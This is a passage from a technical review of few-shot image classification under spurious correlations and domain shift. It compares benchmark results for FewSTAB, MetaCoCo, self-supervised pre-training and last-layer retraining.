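Every method lost accuracy. RENet and ProtoNet had the largest total drops, about 20 points each, and BOIL had by far the smallest, at 2.1. But BOIL wasn't robust. Its accuracy on its worst class was already only 15.2% in random episodes, so it had little room to fall. Its ordinary accuracy in those episodes was 72.8%, so it must have averaged about 87% on the other four classes. Zheng and colleagues don't explain this gap.

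A good part of each drop occurs without a planted cue. Averaged over the ten methods, worst-class accuracy fell by 6.7 points in the control, which used selected queries and random support images, and by 15.1 points with the planted cue. On *tiered*ImageNet, a larger relative of *mini*ImageNet, the figures were 15.8 and 26.1, so about 60% of the drop occurred without planting. Images that lack the usual attributes of their class may be hard to recognise under any conditions. Some cues will also occur in random support sets by accident, so the control doesn't fully separate difficulty from spurious correlation.

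The further loss from planting a cue in the support set is the best available estimate of how strongly each method follows such a cue. Leaving out BOIL, this loss ranged only from 20% for R2D2 to 26% for ProtoNet, with the transfer methods, Baseline++ and RFS, in between. These results give little sign that training in episodes protects a classifier, as Yue and colleagues had suggested, or makes it much more vulnerable.

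ProtoNet and R2D2 both train in episodes and compute a new head from frozen features. ProtoNet's worst-class accuracy was 1.1 points higher than R2D2's in random episodes but 3.3 points lower with the planted cue. A colour shared by all five vases stays at full strength in ProtoNet's prototype. R2D2's ridge regression can give such a feature less weight, but there is no obvious reason it would here, because the colour predicts the class perfectly in these episodes. The two methods also train different encoders. On CUB's bird photographs, ProtoNet stayed ahead, by 60.1% to 58.7%.

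The kind of cue affected the drop in accuracy more than the method did. Accuracy on *mini*ImageNet fell by an average of 5.1 points when the queries only lacked their class's planted attribute (a vase that isn't blue), and by 13.3 points when they also had another class's attribute (a green vase in an episode with green bowls).

Accuracy dropped less in 1-shot episodes than in 5-shot episodes. ProtoNet, for example, lost 7.9 points with one support image and 19.9 with five. Most of this difference seems to come from the lower starting accuracy in 1-shot episodes, because the relative losses were similar. ProtoNet lost 36% of its worst-class accuracy with one support image and 38% with five, and RFS lost 34% in both cases. Zheng and colleagues give a different explanation, that a single image can't demonstrate a correlation well.

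### Did the ranking change?

FewSTAB ranks the methods in almost the same order as worst-class accuracy in random episodes, which suggests that spurious cues do not affect some methods much more than others. Zheng and colleagues compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when they are identical. With five support images it was 0.95 on *mini*ImageNet, 0.90 on *tiered*ImageNet and 0.94 on CUB, and with one it was at least 0.96. They describe the lower 5-shot values as new robustness patterns, but with correlations this high, someone who chose a method by its worst-class accuracy in random episodes would rarely choose differently after seeing the FewSTAB results.

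The gap between methods changed more. On *tiered*ImageNet, seven of the ten scored between 57.2% and 64.2% on their worst class in random episodes. With the planted cue, those seven scored between 29.5% and 31.2%, with margins of error of about 0.7 points. The better methods lost almost all the advantage they had in random episodes, and their order within that narrow range means little.

The scores also depend on which attributes the captioning model detects. Zheng and colleagues repeated the selection with a second model, BLIP, and found that on *mini*ImageNet each model detected only about a third of the attributes that the other did. The ranking of the methods was still nearly the same, with correlations of 0.98 or more, but the size of the drop was less stable. On CUB, where BLIP sometimes listed bird parts as if they were spurious attributes, ProtoNet's worst-class accuracy with a planted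 cue was 64.7% with BLIP and 60.1% with the original captioning model.

### Is self-supervision unsuited to this shift?

The full MetaCoCo results don't support Zhang and colleagues' broad conclusion that self-supervised learning is unsuitable for few-shot classification with spurious correlations. Their main example is ProtoNet, whose 1-shot accuracy fell from 43.1% to 40.7% when a rotation task was added. The table shows ProtoNet with and without added self-supervised tasks, which are rotation, jigsaw puzzles or both. SSFSL, HTS, SLA and BF3S are different methods of including these tasks in training.

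| Encoder | Added task | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 43.1 | 57.8 |
| | Rotation (SSFSL) | 40.7 | 54.3 |
| | Rotation (HTS) | 42.1 | 55.1 |
| | Jigsaw (SSFSL) | 45.4 | 58.9 |
| | Rotation and jigsaw (SSFSL) | 44.5 | 59.0 |
| ResNet-12 | None | 42.7 | 59.5 |
| | Rotation (SLA) | 40.3 | 58.1 |
| | Rotation (HTS) | 43.2 | 60.5 |
| WRN-28-10 | None | 43.7 | 60.8 |
| | Rotation (BF3S) | 43.8 | 57.6 |
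| | Rotation (HTS) | 45.3 | 62.3 |

Five of the eight additions raised accuracy with one support image, and four of the eight did with five support images. HTS lowered accuracy with ResNet-18 but raised it with the other two encoders. Jigsaw puzzles helped in both cases where Zhang and colleagues tried them. Rotation might do worse here because many test classes, such as bowls and clouds, don't have a clear top and bottom, but nobody has tested that explanation on MetaCoCo.

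SimCLR and MoCo are even harder to reconcile with the claim, since they beat the plain baseline by over ten points with one support image and by nearly as much with five. Both used a ResNet-50 encoder, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test with any supervised method, so the encoder may account for part of the lead. Its size alone is unlikely to explain the lead, since ProtoNet did far worse with WRN-28-10, which is also a large network. The table also marks both methods as using labels in episodic training, so they may not have been purely self-supervised. LP-FT-FB came within about two points of SimCLR with the smaller ResNet-12. A 2022 method by Yang, Wang and Zhu that adds contrastive learning to few-shot classification did as well with the same small encoder, at 58.0% and 69.3%.

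Zheng and colleagues used FewSTAB to measure how much accuracy drops for three methods that learn without labels on 5-shot *mini*ImageNet episodes. Worst-class accuracy fell from 45.6% to 27.8% for UniSiam, from 42.2% to 25.5% for PsCo and from 55.2% to 37.3% for BECLR. These drops of 17 to 18 points are about the same as those of RFS and CAN, so learning without labels made little difference.

### Do methods built for shift do better?

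Zhang and colleagues also tested two techniques designed for new domains. ATA generates difficult training tasks, and FT randomly rescales and shifts features during training. They added each to three few-shot classifiers. ATA lowered accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. FT had larger effects in both directions. With five support images, it raised a graph-based classifier from 61.9% to 65.9% but lowered TPN, which spreads labels from support images to similar queries, from 60.6% to 55.8%. Training on simulated new domains apparently doesn't teach a network which features to ignore when the domain stays the same.

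IFSL was designed to handle spurious correlations, so both benchmarks test it fairly. The table shows average accuracy on MetaCoCo and worst-class accuracy on FewSTAB's *mini*ImageNet episodes, before and after adding IFSL. MTL adapts a pre-trained network by learning to rescale its weights, and SIB is a meta-learner that uses the unlabelled queries.

| Method | MetaCoCo, 1-shot | MetaCoCo, 5-shot | FewSTAB, 1-shot | FewSTAB, 5-shot |
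|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.1 → 43.4 | 54.0 → 55.0 | 13.3 → 12.1 | 28.7 → 29.8 |
| MatchingNet | 43.7 → 44.1 | 56.1 → 55.9 | 17.4 → 17.7 | 30.5 → 31.5 |
| MTL | 43.8 → 43.4 | 57.2 → 56.9 | 37.3 → 40.2 | 49.5 → 52.7 |
| SIB | 48.4 → 48.0 | 58.5 → 58.4 | 30.1 → 27.1 | 46.7 → 46.7 |

On MetaCoCo, IFSL changed accuracy by no more than about one point, and six of the eight changes were losses. On FewSTAB, MTL gained about three points in both settings, but SIB lost three with one support image, and most of the other changes were close to the margins of error. Zheng and colleagues describe IFSL as effective overall with some exceptions, but the evidence is clear only for MTL. MAML had gained 5.5 points from IFSL in ordinary *mini*ImageNet episodes, but on both benchmarks it gained about one point with five support images and lost about one with a single image. This makes it less likely that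 the original gain came from removing a spurious cue.

### Later uses and a test with sound

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses MetaCoCo's images to test whether a model can recognise that an image belongs to none of its classes when it shares a spurious attribute with one of them. The researchers first relabelled images and removed duplicates and irrelevant pictures, so some errors had survived the original 2,500 hours of checking. Those errors may also have lowered the few-shot accuracies.

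The closest successor to the two benchmarks, *SpurAudio*, uses sound instead of images. Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed recordings of a target sound, such as coughing, with unrelated backgrounds, such as a vacuum cleaner. They paired each target class with four kinds of background, set 8 decibels quieter than the target, and kept 16,378 of about 50,000 mixtures after checking them by ear. In matched episodes, the support and query recordings of a class share their backgrounds. In shifted episodes, a class's recordings have backgrounds that may also appear with other classes.

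This design fixes two weaknesses of the image benchmarks. Both kinds of episode use the same target sounds, so the accuracy gap doesn't also reflect a change of classes, as it does when comparing MetaCoCo with *mini*ImageNet. Researchers can also remove the background entirely and test the target alone without enlarging it, whereas cropping an image around an animal makes the animal larger.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues found that many few-shot methods lost a lot of accuracy in the shifted episodes. Methods that scored about the same in matched episodes could differ markedly in shifted ones, unlike on FewSTAB, where the methods' ranking hardly changed. The researchers attribute these differences to how each method's classifier head works with the features. The losses persisted when they replaced the small encoders with large, frozen, pre-trained audio models and combined these with different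 heads. This is evidence that small networks aren't the only cause of the failures. However, a background sound overlaps its target in a way that grass in a photo doesn't overlap a dog, so the result may not hold for an image encoder such as DINOv3.

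## Does self-supervision help few-shot classifiers under shift?

Self-supervised training has helped few-shot classifiers under shift mainly when the unlabelled images came from the test domain. With images from the training domain alone, it usually did about as well as training on labels, or worse. Unlabelled images from an unrelated domain sometimes lowered accuracy. This pattern is often hard to see in published comparisons because the self-supervised model also had more images, a different encoder or unlabelled pictures of the novel classes. For example, SimCLR led on MetaCoCo but used a larger encoder.

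### Adding a puzzle to labelled training

Su, Maji and Hariharan (2019), in *When Does Self-supervision Improve Few-shot Learning?*, kept ProtoNet's labelled episodes and gave its ResNet-18 encoder a second task. One head classified the query images as usual. Another solved a jigsaw puzzle or predicted a rotation, and training lowered the sum of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{few-shot}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pretext}}$$

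Both tasks used the same images, so extra data can't explain the results. On novel classes from the training dataset, the jigsaw task raised 5-way 5-shot accuracy from 87.3% to 89.8% on birds and from 89.2% to 92.2% on flowers, but by less than a point on cars and aircraft. The rotation task didn't help on flowers or aircraft. Su and colleagues suspected it was too hard for symmetrical flowers and too easy for aircraft, which are usually horizontal. Rotation had mixed effects on MetaCoCo too.

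The jigsaw task helped more when labelled data was scarce. With only a fifth of the car images, its gain grew from 0.7 to 7.0 points. Self-supervision could not replace the labels, though. Averaged over five datasets, an encoder trained on rotation alone scored 33.7%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary supervised training.

Su and colleagues then kept labels for only a fifth of each dataset. Adding the remaining images, without labels, to the pretext task helped. The benefit shrank when they replaced some of these unlabeled images with images from four other datasets. On three of the five datasets, the small in-domain set alone worked better than a set five times as large that included outside images.

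Outside images drawn at random from a pool of about 2.2 million lowered accuracy on cars, dogs and flowers. Su and colleagues avoided this by training a classifier to distinguish the pool from the labelled dataset, then using the pool images it rated most like the dataset. These images improved accuracy on all five datasets.

These experiments show that unlabelled images from the wrong domain can hurt accuracy, but they don't test classifiers on a new domain, because the test images always came from the same dataset as the labelled ones. The CrossTransformers experiments come closer to doing so, and in them SimCLR episodes raised accuracy only slightly on average.

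### Doing without base-class labels

In *Shot in the Dark*, Chen, Maji and Learned-Miller (2021) trained MoCo-v2 without labels, froze the encoder and fitted a logistic regression on each support set. They trained one version on base-class images only and another on those plus every image of the novel classes, including the queries. The table gives percentage accuracy on *mini*ImageNet. All methods use a ResNet-101 encoder except EPNet, a transductive method that uses WRN-28-10.

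| Training | Base labels | Unlabelled novel images | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Yes | No | 62.7 | 77.6 |
| MoCo-v2 | No | No | 57.5 | 77.2 |
| Both sets of features joined | Yes | No | 65.6 | 81.6 |
| EPNet | Yes | Yes | 80.2 | 88.9 |
| MoCo-v2 | No | Yes | 80.4 | 92.8 |

The paper's main result is that MoCo beats EPNet by 3.9 points with five support images. The lead is 3.5 points when both methods use WRN-28-10, and there is almost no lead with one support image. With a ResNet-12, MoCo scored 86.9%, below EPNet.

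Most of MoCo's success came from the novel images, which raised its 5-shot accuracy by 15.6 points. Replacing labels with MoCo on the base images alone lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Joining the two sets of features helped with most encoders. The paper says it helped with all of them, but its table shows accuracy falling from 79.4% to 73.3% with the modified ResNet-12 common in few-shot research.

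Chen and colleagues also tested encoders trained on *mini*ImageNet or *tiered*ImageNet on two other datasets, Caltech-256 (everyday objects) and CUB (birds). With one support image, supervised features were clearly better than MoCo's self-supervised features, even when MoCo had trained on additional classes from the source dataset. MoCo caught up only when labels were plentiful, and led by 0.6 points on Caltech-256 with 80 labelled images per class. When unlabelled bird pictures were added to the training images, MoCo beat the supervised baseline on birds by 15 points with one support image and 13 with five.

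MoCo also needed more images than supervised training did. When Chen and colleagues cut *mini*ImageNet to a fifth of its size, the supervised baseline overtook even the version of MoCo that had trained on novel images.

**Episodes without labels.** Contrastive training teaches an encoder to match two views of one image, while a few-shot classifier must match different images of one class. PsCo, which Jang, Lee and Shin (2023) introduced in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning via Few-shot Pseudo-supervised Contrastive Learning*, brings the two tasks closer together. It treats each of the *N* images in a batch as the query for a class of its own, then searches a queue of earlier images for *K* support images per class. With *z<sub>i</sub>* for the features of a query and *z̃<sub>j</sub>* for those of a queued image, it looks for the assignment

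$$\max_{A} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, z_i \cdot \tilde z_j \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j A_{ij} = K, \quad \sum_i A_{ij} \le 1$$

where *A<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if image *j* supports class *i* and 0 otherwise. The second condition stops one image from supporting two classes. Since an exact search at every step would take too long, PsCo uses a fast approximation. The encoder then learns to match each query to its support images, along with MoCo's usual task. As the features improve, so do the invented classes.

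Jang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet and tested them on 5-way 5-shot episodes from eight other datasets.

| Test images | BYOL | BYOL with PsCo | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 67.5 | 82.1 | 89.1 |
| Cars | 45.7 | 56.2 | 75.2 |
| Places | 75.4 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Plantae (plants) | 56.9 | 71.1 | 72.9 |
| CropDiseases | 80.8 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| EuroSAT | 77.7 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
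| ISIC | 37.3 | 42.9 | 43.3 |
| ChestX | 24.2 | 26.1 | 25.4 |

The models in each column have the same encoder design and source images, and none had unlabelled images from the test domain. BYOL and MoCo-v2 both did worse than supervised training on all eight datasets. Adding PsCo closed about a third of the gap on cars and two thirds on birds. On the other six datasets, it closed nearly all of the gap or surpassed supervised training. In new domains, PsCo also adjusts two small layers on the support set, so its episodes may not account for the whole gain.

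In a smaller test with a five-layer network trained on *mini*ImageNet, PsCo scored 88.2% on CropDiseases, ahead of MoCo-v2 (81.0%) and supervised MAML (about 77%). On birds, it beat a supervised ProtoNet by less than a percentage point. In the 2026 study by Galan-Cuenca's group, label-free episodes likewise came close to labelled ones in accuracy.

### Unlabelled images from the new domain

A hospital with five labelled X-rays of a rare disease may have thousands that nobody has labelled. Phoo and Hariharan designed STARTUP for such cases, in *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences*. It has three steps:

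1. Train a teacher network on the labelled base classes.
2. Run the teacher on the unlabelled target images and record its probabilities over the base classes. The names are meaningless there, since no skin lesion is a teapot, but images with similar probabilities may still belong together.
3. Train a student on the base labels, on the teacher's probabilities for the target images, and on SimCLR's task for those same images.

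The student minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\text{base}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(\text{target, teacher}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimCLR}}(\text{target})$$

where the middle term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Phoo and Hariharan set aside 20% of each BSCD-FSL dataset as unlabelled images and drew the test episodes from the rest. Unlike in *Shot in the Dark*, the queries were therefore new to the encoder.

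*Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of split and the same ResNet-10 encoder but reached a different conclusion about SimCLR. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy.

| Study | Pre-training | EuroSAT | CropDiseases | ISIC | ChestX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoo and Hariharan | Labels, *mini*ImageNet | 80.3 | 90.2 | 43.1 | 26.7 |
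| | SimCLR, target images | 59.1 | 92.6 | 36.1 | 25.0 |
| | STARTUP | 82.3 | 93.0 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Oh and colleagues | Labels, *mini*ImageNet | 82.7 | 91.5 | 41.8 | 26.3 |
| | SimCLR, target images | 92.4 | 97.2 | 46.8 | 25.6 |

In the 2020 study, SimCLR alone did worse than the supervised baseline on three of the four datasets. When Oh and colleagues tested it two years later, it did better than the baseline on three, and its EuroSAT score was 33 points higher than in 2020. They had changed the batch size, learning rate and augmentation. Stronger augmentation accounts for 6 of the 33 points, since their SimCLR scored 86.4% without the added blurring and grey images. The early conclusion that a few thousand target images were too few for SimCLR was therefore mostly a result of how the researchers had trained it.

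Even very small numbers of target images helped. With just 5% of each target dataset (about 1,400 satellite images or 500 skin lesion images), SimCLR beat supervised pre-training on all of ImageNet for every dataset except ChestX.

Most of STARTUP's gain on ISIC came from the teacher's probabilities rather than self-supervision, since it scored 46.5% without the SimCLR term and 47.2% with it. The unlabelled images also had to come from the test domain. A student trained on unlabelled satellite pictures and tested on crop diseases did worse than the plain transfer baseline. On *mini*ImageNet's own novel classes, where the domain stayed the same, STARTUP and the baseline both scored 54.2% in 1-shot episodes.

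### Domain similarity and few-shot difficulty

Oh and colleagues wanted to predict when self-supervised training on a few target images would beat supervised training on a large source dataset. They used two quantities. Domain similarity compares the source and target classes in the feature space of a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet:

$$\mathrm{Sim} = \exp(-0.01 \cdot \mathrm{EMD}), \qquad \mathrm{EMD} = \min_{f} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert$$

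Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the average feature vector of source class *i*, and *p<sub>j</sub>* is that of target class *j*. If each class is a pile of earth whose size is its share of the images, the earth mover's distance (EMD) is the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn the source piles into the target piles. The amount moved from *i* to *j* is *f<sub>ij</sub>*, and these amounts add up to 1.

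Few-shot difficulty ignores the source. Oh and colleagues trained a network on 20% of the target dataset with its labels, then measured its 5-way accuracy on the rest in per cent:

$$\mathrm{Diff} = \exp(-0.01 \cdot \mathrm{Acc})$$

Accuracy is 99.5% on CropDiseases, which has a difficulty of 0.370, and 39.2% on ChestX, which has a difficulty of 0.676. The table compares supervised pre-training on ImageNet with self-supervised pre-training on target images, for a ResNet-18 tested on 5-shot episodes.

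| Target | Similarity | Difficulty | Supervised, ImageNet | Self-supervised, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | 0.803 | 0.370 | 92.8 | 97.5 |
| ChestX | 0.800 | 0.676 | 25.5 | 28.4 |
| Places | 0.834 | 0.442 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| Plantae | 0.816 | 0.476 | 63.2 | 60.1 |
| Cars | 0.818 | 0.483 | 66.4 | 44.6 |
| Birds | 0.828 | 0.527 | 83.9 | 47.4 |

They concluded that self-supervised training on target images is preferable when the target is unlike the source. When the two are similar, the choice depends on the target's difficulty, and supervised pre-training becomes the better option as the target gets harder. Similarity alone doesn't determine which method works better, since Places and birds, the two targets most like ImageNet, gave opposite results.

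The rule describes these eight datasets well, but it would be hard to apply to a new one. Similarity ranges only from 0.800 to 0.834, and the datasets' ranking depends on the network used to measure it. With one Vision Transformer, EuroSAT moves from fifth to second and birds from second to fifth. Computing the difficulty requires labels for 20% of the target dataset, which someone with five labelled images per class doesn't have.

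The harder datasets also had fewer images per class. A fifth of the Places images gives about 340 per class, compared with 77 for Plantae, 17 for cars and 12 for birds. Self-supervision fell further behind as these numbers dropped, so it may have failed on birds because it had so few pictures of each species. The source dataset matters too. On birds, the self-supervised model made over three times as many errors as the one trained on ImageNet's labels, but in the *mini*ImageNet comparison it made only 1.25 times as many.

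ChestX provides only weak evidence for the rule. The 28.4% score on ChestX came from BYOL, which Oh and colleagues chose for that dataset after comparing results. SimCLR scored 25.3%, no better than supervised training.

Oh and colleagues also trained on the supervised and self-supervised losses together, with a weight of 0.875 on the self-supervised loss. This beat either loss alone on ISIC, ChestX, Places and Plantae, where the two had performed about equally well separately. Training first on source labels and then on target images generally worked even better, especially when the targets resembled the source.

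### Large pre-trained encoders

In *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) started with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet using DINO, a self-supervised method. They then trained it as a ProtoNet on labelled episodes and, optionally, fine-tuned it on altered copies of each test episode's support images. Their results without fine-tuning help separate the effects of the data, the encoder and the objective. The table gives average accuracy on Meta-Dataset.

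| Encoder | Pre-training on ImageNet | No ProtoNet training | ProtoNet training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | – | 62.9 |
| | With labels | 62.4 | 70.2 |
| | DINO | 63.8 | 72.4 |
| ViT-small | None | – | 52.8 |
| | With labels | 67.5 | 79.3 |
| | DINO | 67.4 | 78.4 |
| ViT-base | DINO | – | 79.2 |

DINO pre-training raised final accuracy by 9.5 points for ResNet-50 and 25.6 for ViT-small. Most of this gain came from the extra images, since pre-training on the same images with labels did nearly as well or slightly better. Switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-small added 6.0 points, although the two are about the same size, and moving to the larger ViT-base added only 0.8.

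These averages are weak evidence about new domains, since eight of the ten sources also supplied training classes. ImageNet also contains pictures of many of the novel classes, so DINO had some of the same early exposure to them that helped MoCo in *Shot in the Dark*. Hu and colleagues doubt that this exposure matters much, because an encoder trained on captioned pictures from another collection did about as well.

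In a harder test, the ProtoNet training used ImageNet alone. Average accuracy on the other nine sources was 67.7%, and fine-tuning raised it to 77.9%. The step size for fine-tuning was chosen using five extra labelled tasks from each domain. With the ResNet-50, the whole procedure averaged 73.3% over all ten sources, slightly below the 74.3% listed for CrossTransformers, which has a smaller encoder and no separate pre-training.

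On BSCD-FSL, training on unlabelled target images sometimes gave higher accuracy than this procedure. Hu and colleagues' ViT-small reached 86.0% on EuroSAT and 93.0% on CropDiseases, while the ResNet-10 that Oh and colleagues trained with SimCLR on a few thousand target images reached 92.4% and 97.2%. ViT-small, the larger pre-trained model, did better on skin lesions (50.1% against 46.8%), and both models scored below 28% on ChestX.

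Several results from 2025 and 2026 use the newer encoders DINOv2 and DINOv3, but they come from related tasks rather than few-shot classification itself. *Training-free Cross-domain Few-shot Segmentation via Robust Semantic Representation and Matching* (2026) outlines objects in satellite images, skin photographs and X-rays using a DINOv3 encoder with no further training. Its method beat the best method trained on source data by 3.4 points with one support image and 2.7 with five. This suggests that a strong encoder can make episode training unnecessary, at least for segmentation.

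But a newer encoder isn't always better. In *SubspaceAD* (2026), which detects defects from a few normal examples, the largest DINOv3 did no better than DINOv2. When Siméoni and colleagues fitted linear heads on 12 small datasets, DINOv3 averaged 93.0% and DINOv2 92.6%, a much narrower gap than on ObjectNet.

Training on images from the relevant domain still helps large encoders. *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations* (2026) trained encoders on unlabelled plant photographs with a variant of DINOv2, and they beat ImageNet-trained encoders on every few-shot plant dataset tested. The largest also beat BioCLIP, a supervised biology model, on pictures of plant diseases absent from its own training data. In *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), which doesn't use few-shot episodes, further training with DINO's loss raised the accuracy of the caption-trained SigLIP 2 in the worst region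 of FMoW from 30.0% to 35.1%, and adding metadata to that training raised it to 36.8%.

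## How much of the loss can be recovered after training?

Refitting part of a classifier after training can show where its loss of accuracy came from. If a new linear head restores accuracy on shifted images, the encoder kept the core features and the old head weighted them poorly. If it doesn't, the features may be missing, or present in a form that a linear head can't use.

### Retraining only the last layer

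Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this check into a repair:

1. Train a network on the whole training set in the ordinary way, spurious correlation included.
2. Take held-out images with labels for both class and spurious attribute. Keep every image from the smallest group and draw the same number from each of the others.
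3. Discard the old head and compute the frozen encoder's features for these balanced images.
4. Fit a logistic regression on the features, with a penalty λ on the size of its weights:

$$\min_{w,b} \sum_{(x,y)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(w \cdot f(x) + b,\; y\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the weights.

In the balanced images, the background no longer predicts the bird, so the new head is less likely to rely on it. The penalty sets many weights to zero, which helps because a balanced Waterbirds subset has only 532 images, while the encoder has 2,048 features.

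The table compares the new head with Group DRO (Sagawa et al.), which trains the whole network to lower the loss on its worst group. Mean accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Method | Worst group | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 74.9 | 98.1 |
| | New head | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| | Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | Ordinary training | 46.9 | 95.3 |
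| | New head | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| | Group DRO | 88.9 | 92.9 |

The new head raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 points on CelebA, so most of the original failure came from the old head. Mean accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets because the spurious cue had matched the correct label for most images.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but this rose to 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. The first network could therefore recognise the birds almost as well as the second, even though it could have classified its training images by background alone.

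### Where did the recovered features come from?

These networks started from ImageNet encoders, which already represented birds. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% from fitting a balanced head on an ImageNet ResNet-50 encoder that had never been trained on Waterbirds. Training the encoder on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. Waterbirds is therefore a weak test of whether a network learns core features despite a spurious correlation. On CelebA and FMoW, training on the target dataset helped every encoder tested.

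They then compared ResNet-50 networks that started from random weights with ones pre-trained on ImageNet using labels, DINO, SimCLR or Barlow Twins. They trained each network on the labelled dataset and refitted its head on balanced images. Supervised pre-training gave the best results, but the three self-supervised methods came close. Networks that started from random weights did much worse on Waterbirds and FMoW and somewhat worse on CelebA.

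Every encoder had also learned from the dataset's labels, so this comparison doesn't show how much a purely self-supervised encoder retains. Frozen encoders can be roughly compared on Waterbirds, where the supervised ResNet-50 scored 88.2% and the ImageNet SimSiam encoder tested by Hamidieh and colleagues scored 79.3%. The two studies differed in other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

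Izmailov and colleagues also refitted the heads of networks trained with Group DRO. Before refitting, Group DRO scored 90.7% on Waterbirds and 90.6% on CelebA, compared with 68.9% and 44.0% for ordinary training. After refitting, ordinary training was 1.2 points ahead on Waterbirds and Group DRO was 1.7 points ahead on CelebA. Group DRO had therefore improved the head much more than the encoder. LateTVG, by contrast, is designed to change the encoder during pre-training.

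### Features that mix the lesion with the cue

Recovery was less complete on a medical dataset. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive. Nearly half of the benign images show coloured patches stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. They digitally added patches to malignant images to create the missing group, then retrained the head on 240 images, 60 from each group.

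| Group | Old head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, added patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report a worst-group gain of 21 points, but that is the gain for the group that was worst under the old head. Under the new head, the worst group is benign lesions without patches, at 77.7%, so the lowest group accuracy rose by only 13 points.

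The figures also give reason to doubt that patches were the main cause of the original errors. If the old head had treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have done worse on malignant lesions with patches than on those without, but the two accuracies are almost the same. The old head may have missed malignant lesions because the training set had over seven times as many benign ones. The new head is 13 points more accurate on malignant lesions with patches than on those without, possibly because it learned to recognise the digitally added patches, which appeared only on malignant images.

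Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image activated individual features. Some features responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and the new head gave many of the patch features a weight of zero. But it kept some features that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. A head has only one weight for such a feature, so it can't keep the response to the lesion and drop the response to the patch, unless other features happen to cancel the patch response. Le and colleagues mapped only a few examples and caution that the maps may be inaccurate.

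### New head or whole network?

Fine-tuning the whole network can correct the features as well as the head, but it can also damage the features. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied this using only labelled images from the original distribution, so their shifted accuracies correspond to *S*.

They explain the damage with a linear encoder *B* and head *v*, which predict *v*ᵀ*Bx*. If the rows of *X* are the training images and *Y* holds the correct outputs, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the encoder is

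$$\nabla_B \mathcal{L} = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

For any direction *u* at right angles to all the training images, *Xu* is zero, so training doesn't change the encoder's response to *u*. Training changes only its response to variation present in the training images, but the same head has to work with both the changed and the unchanged responses.

Suppose the correct output is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, the pre-trained encoder produces the single feature *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the training images vary only in *x*₁. With the encoder frozen, the new head learns a weight of 2, and the network predicts correctly on both training and new images. If training instead updates both the encoder and the head, starting from a head weight of zero, the head's weight and the encoder's response to *x*₁ grow together until their product is 2, at about 1.25 and 1.6, respectively. The encoder's response to *x*₂ is still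 1, so the network predicts 2*x*₁ + 1.25*x*₂. It makes no errors on the training images but underestimates the effect of *x*₂ on new ones.

Fitting the head first brings its weight to 2 before full tuning begins, so no error is left to distort the encoder. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the head and then tuning the whole network. Their proofs cover only two-layer linear networks with good pre-trained features and a large shift, but the researchers also tested the idea on ten shifted datasets.

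Averaged over all ten shifted datasets, full tuning scored 59.3%, a new head 66.2%, and the two steps in sequence 68.9%. On the original distributions, the scores were 85.1%, 82.9% and 85.7%. Five of the ten results came from CLIP, which learned from captions. The next table separates these from the five that came from self-supervised encoders, which were MoCo-v2 trained on ImageNet and a variant of MoCo trained on unlabelled satellite images. Living-17 and Entity-30 test the same broad classes with different subtypes, such as brown bears after training on black bears.

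| Shifted images | Encoder | Whole network | New head | Head, then network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL, after CIFAR-10 | MoCo-v2 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1, after CIFAR-10 | MoCo-v2 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | MoCo-v2 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | MoCo-v2 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| FMoW, Africa and Europe | Satellite MoCo | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Average of these five | Self-supervised | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
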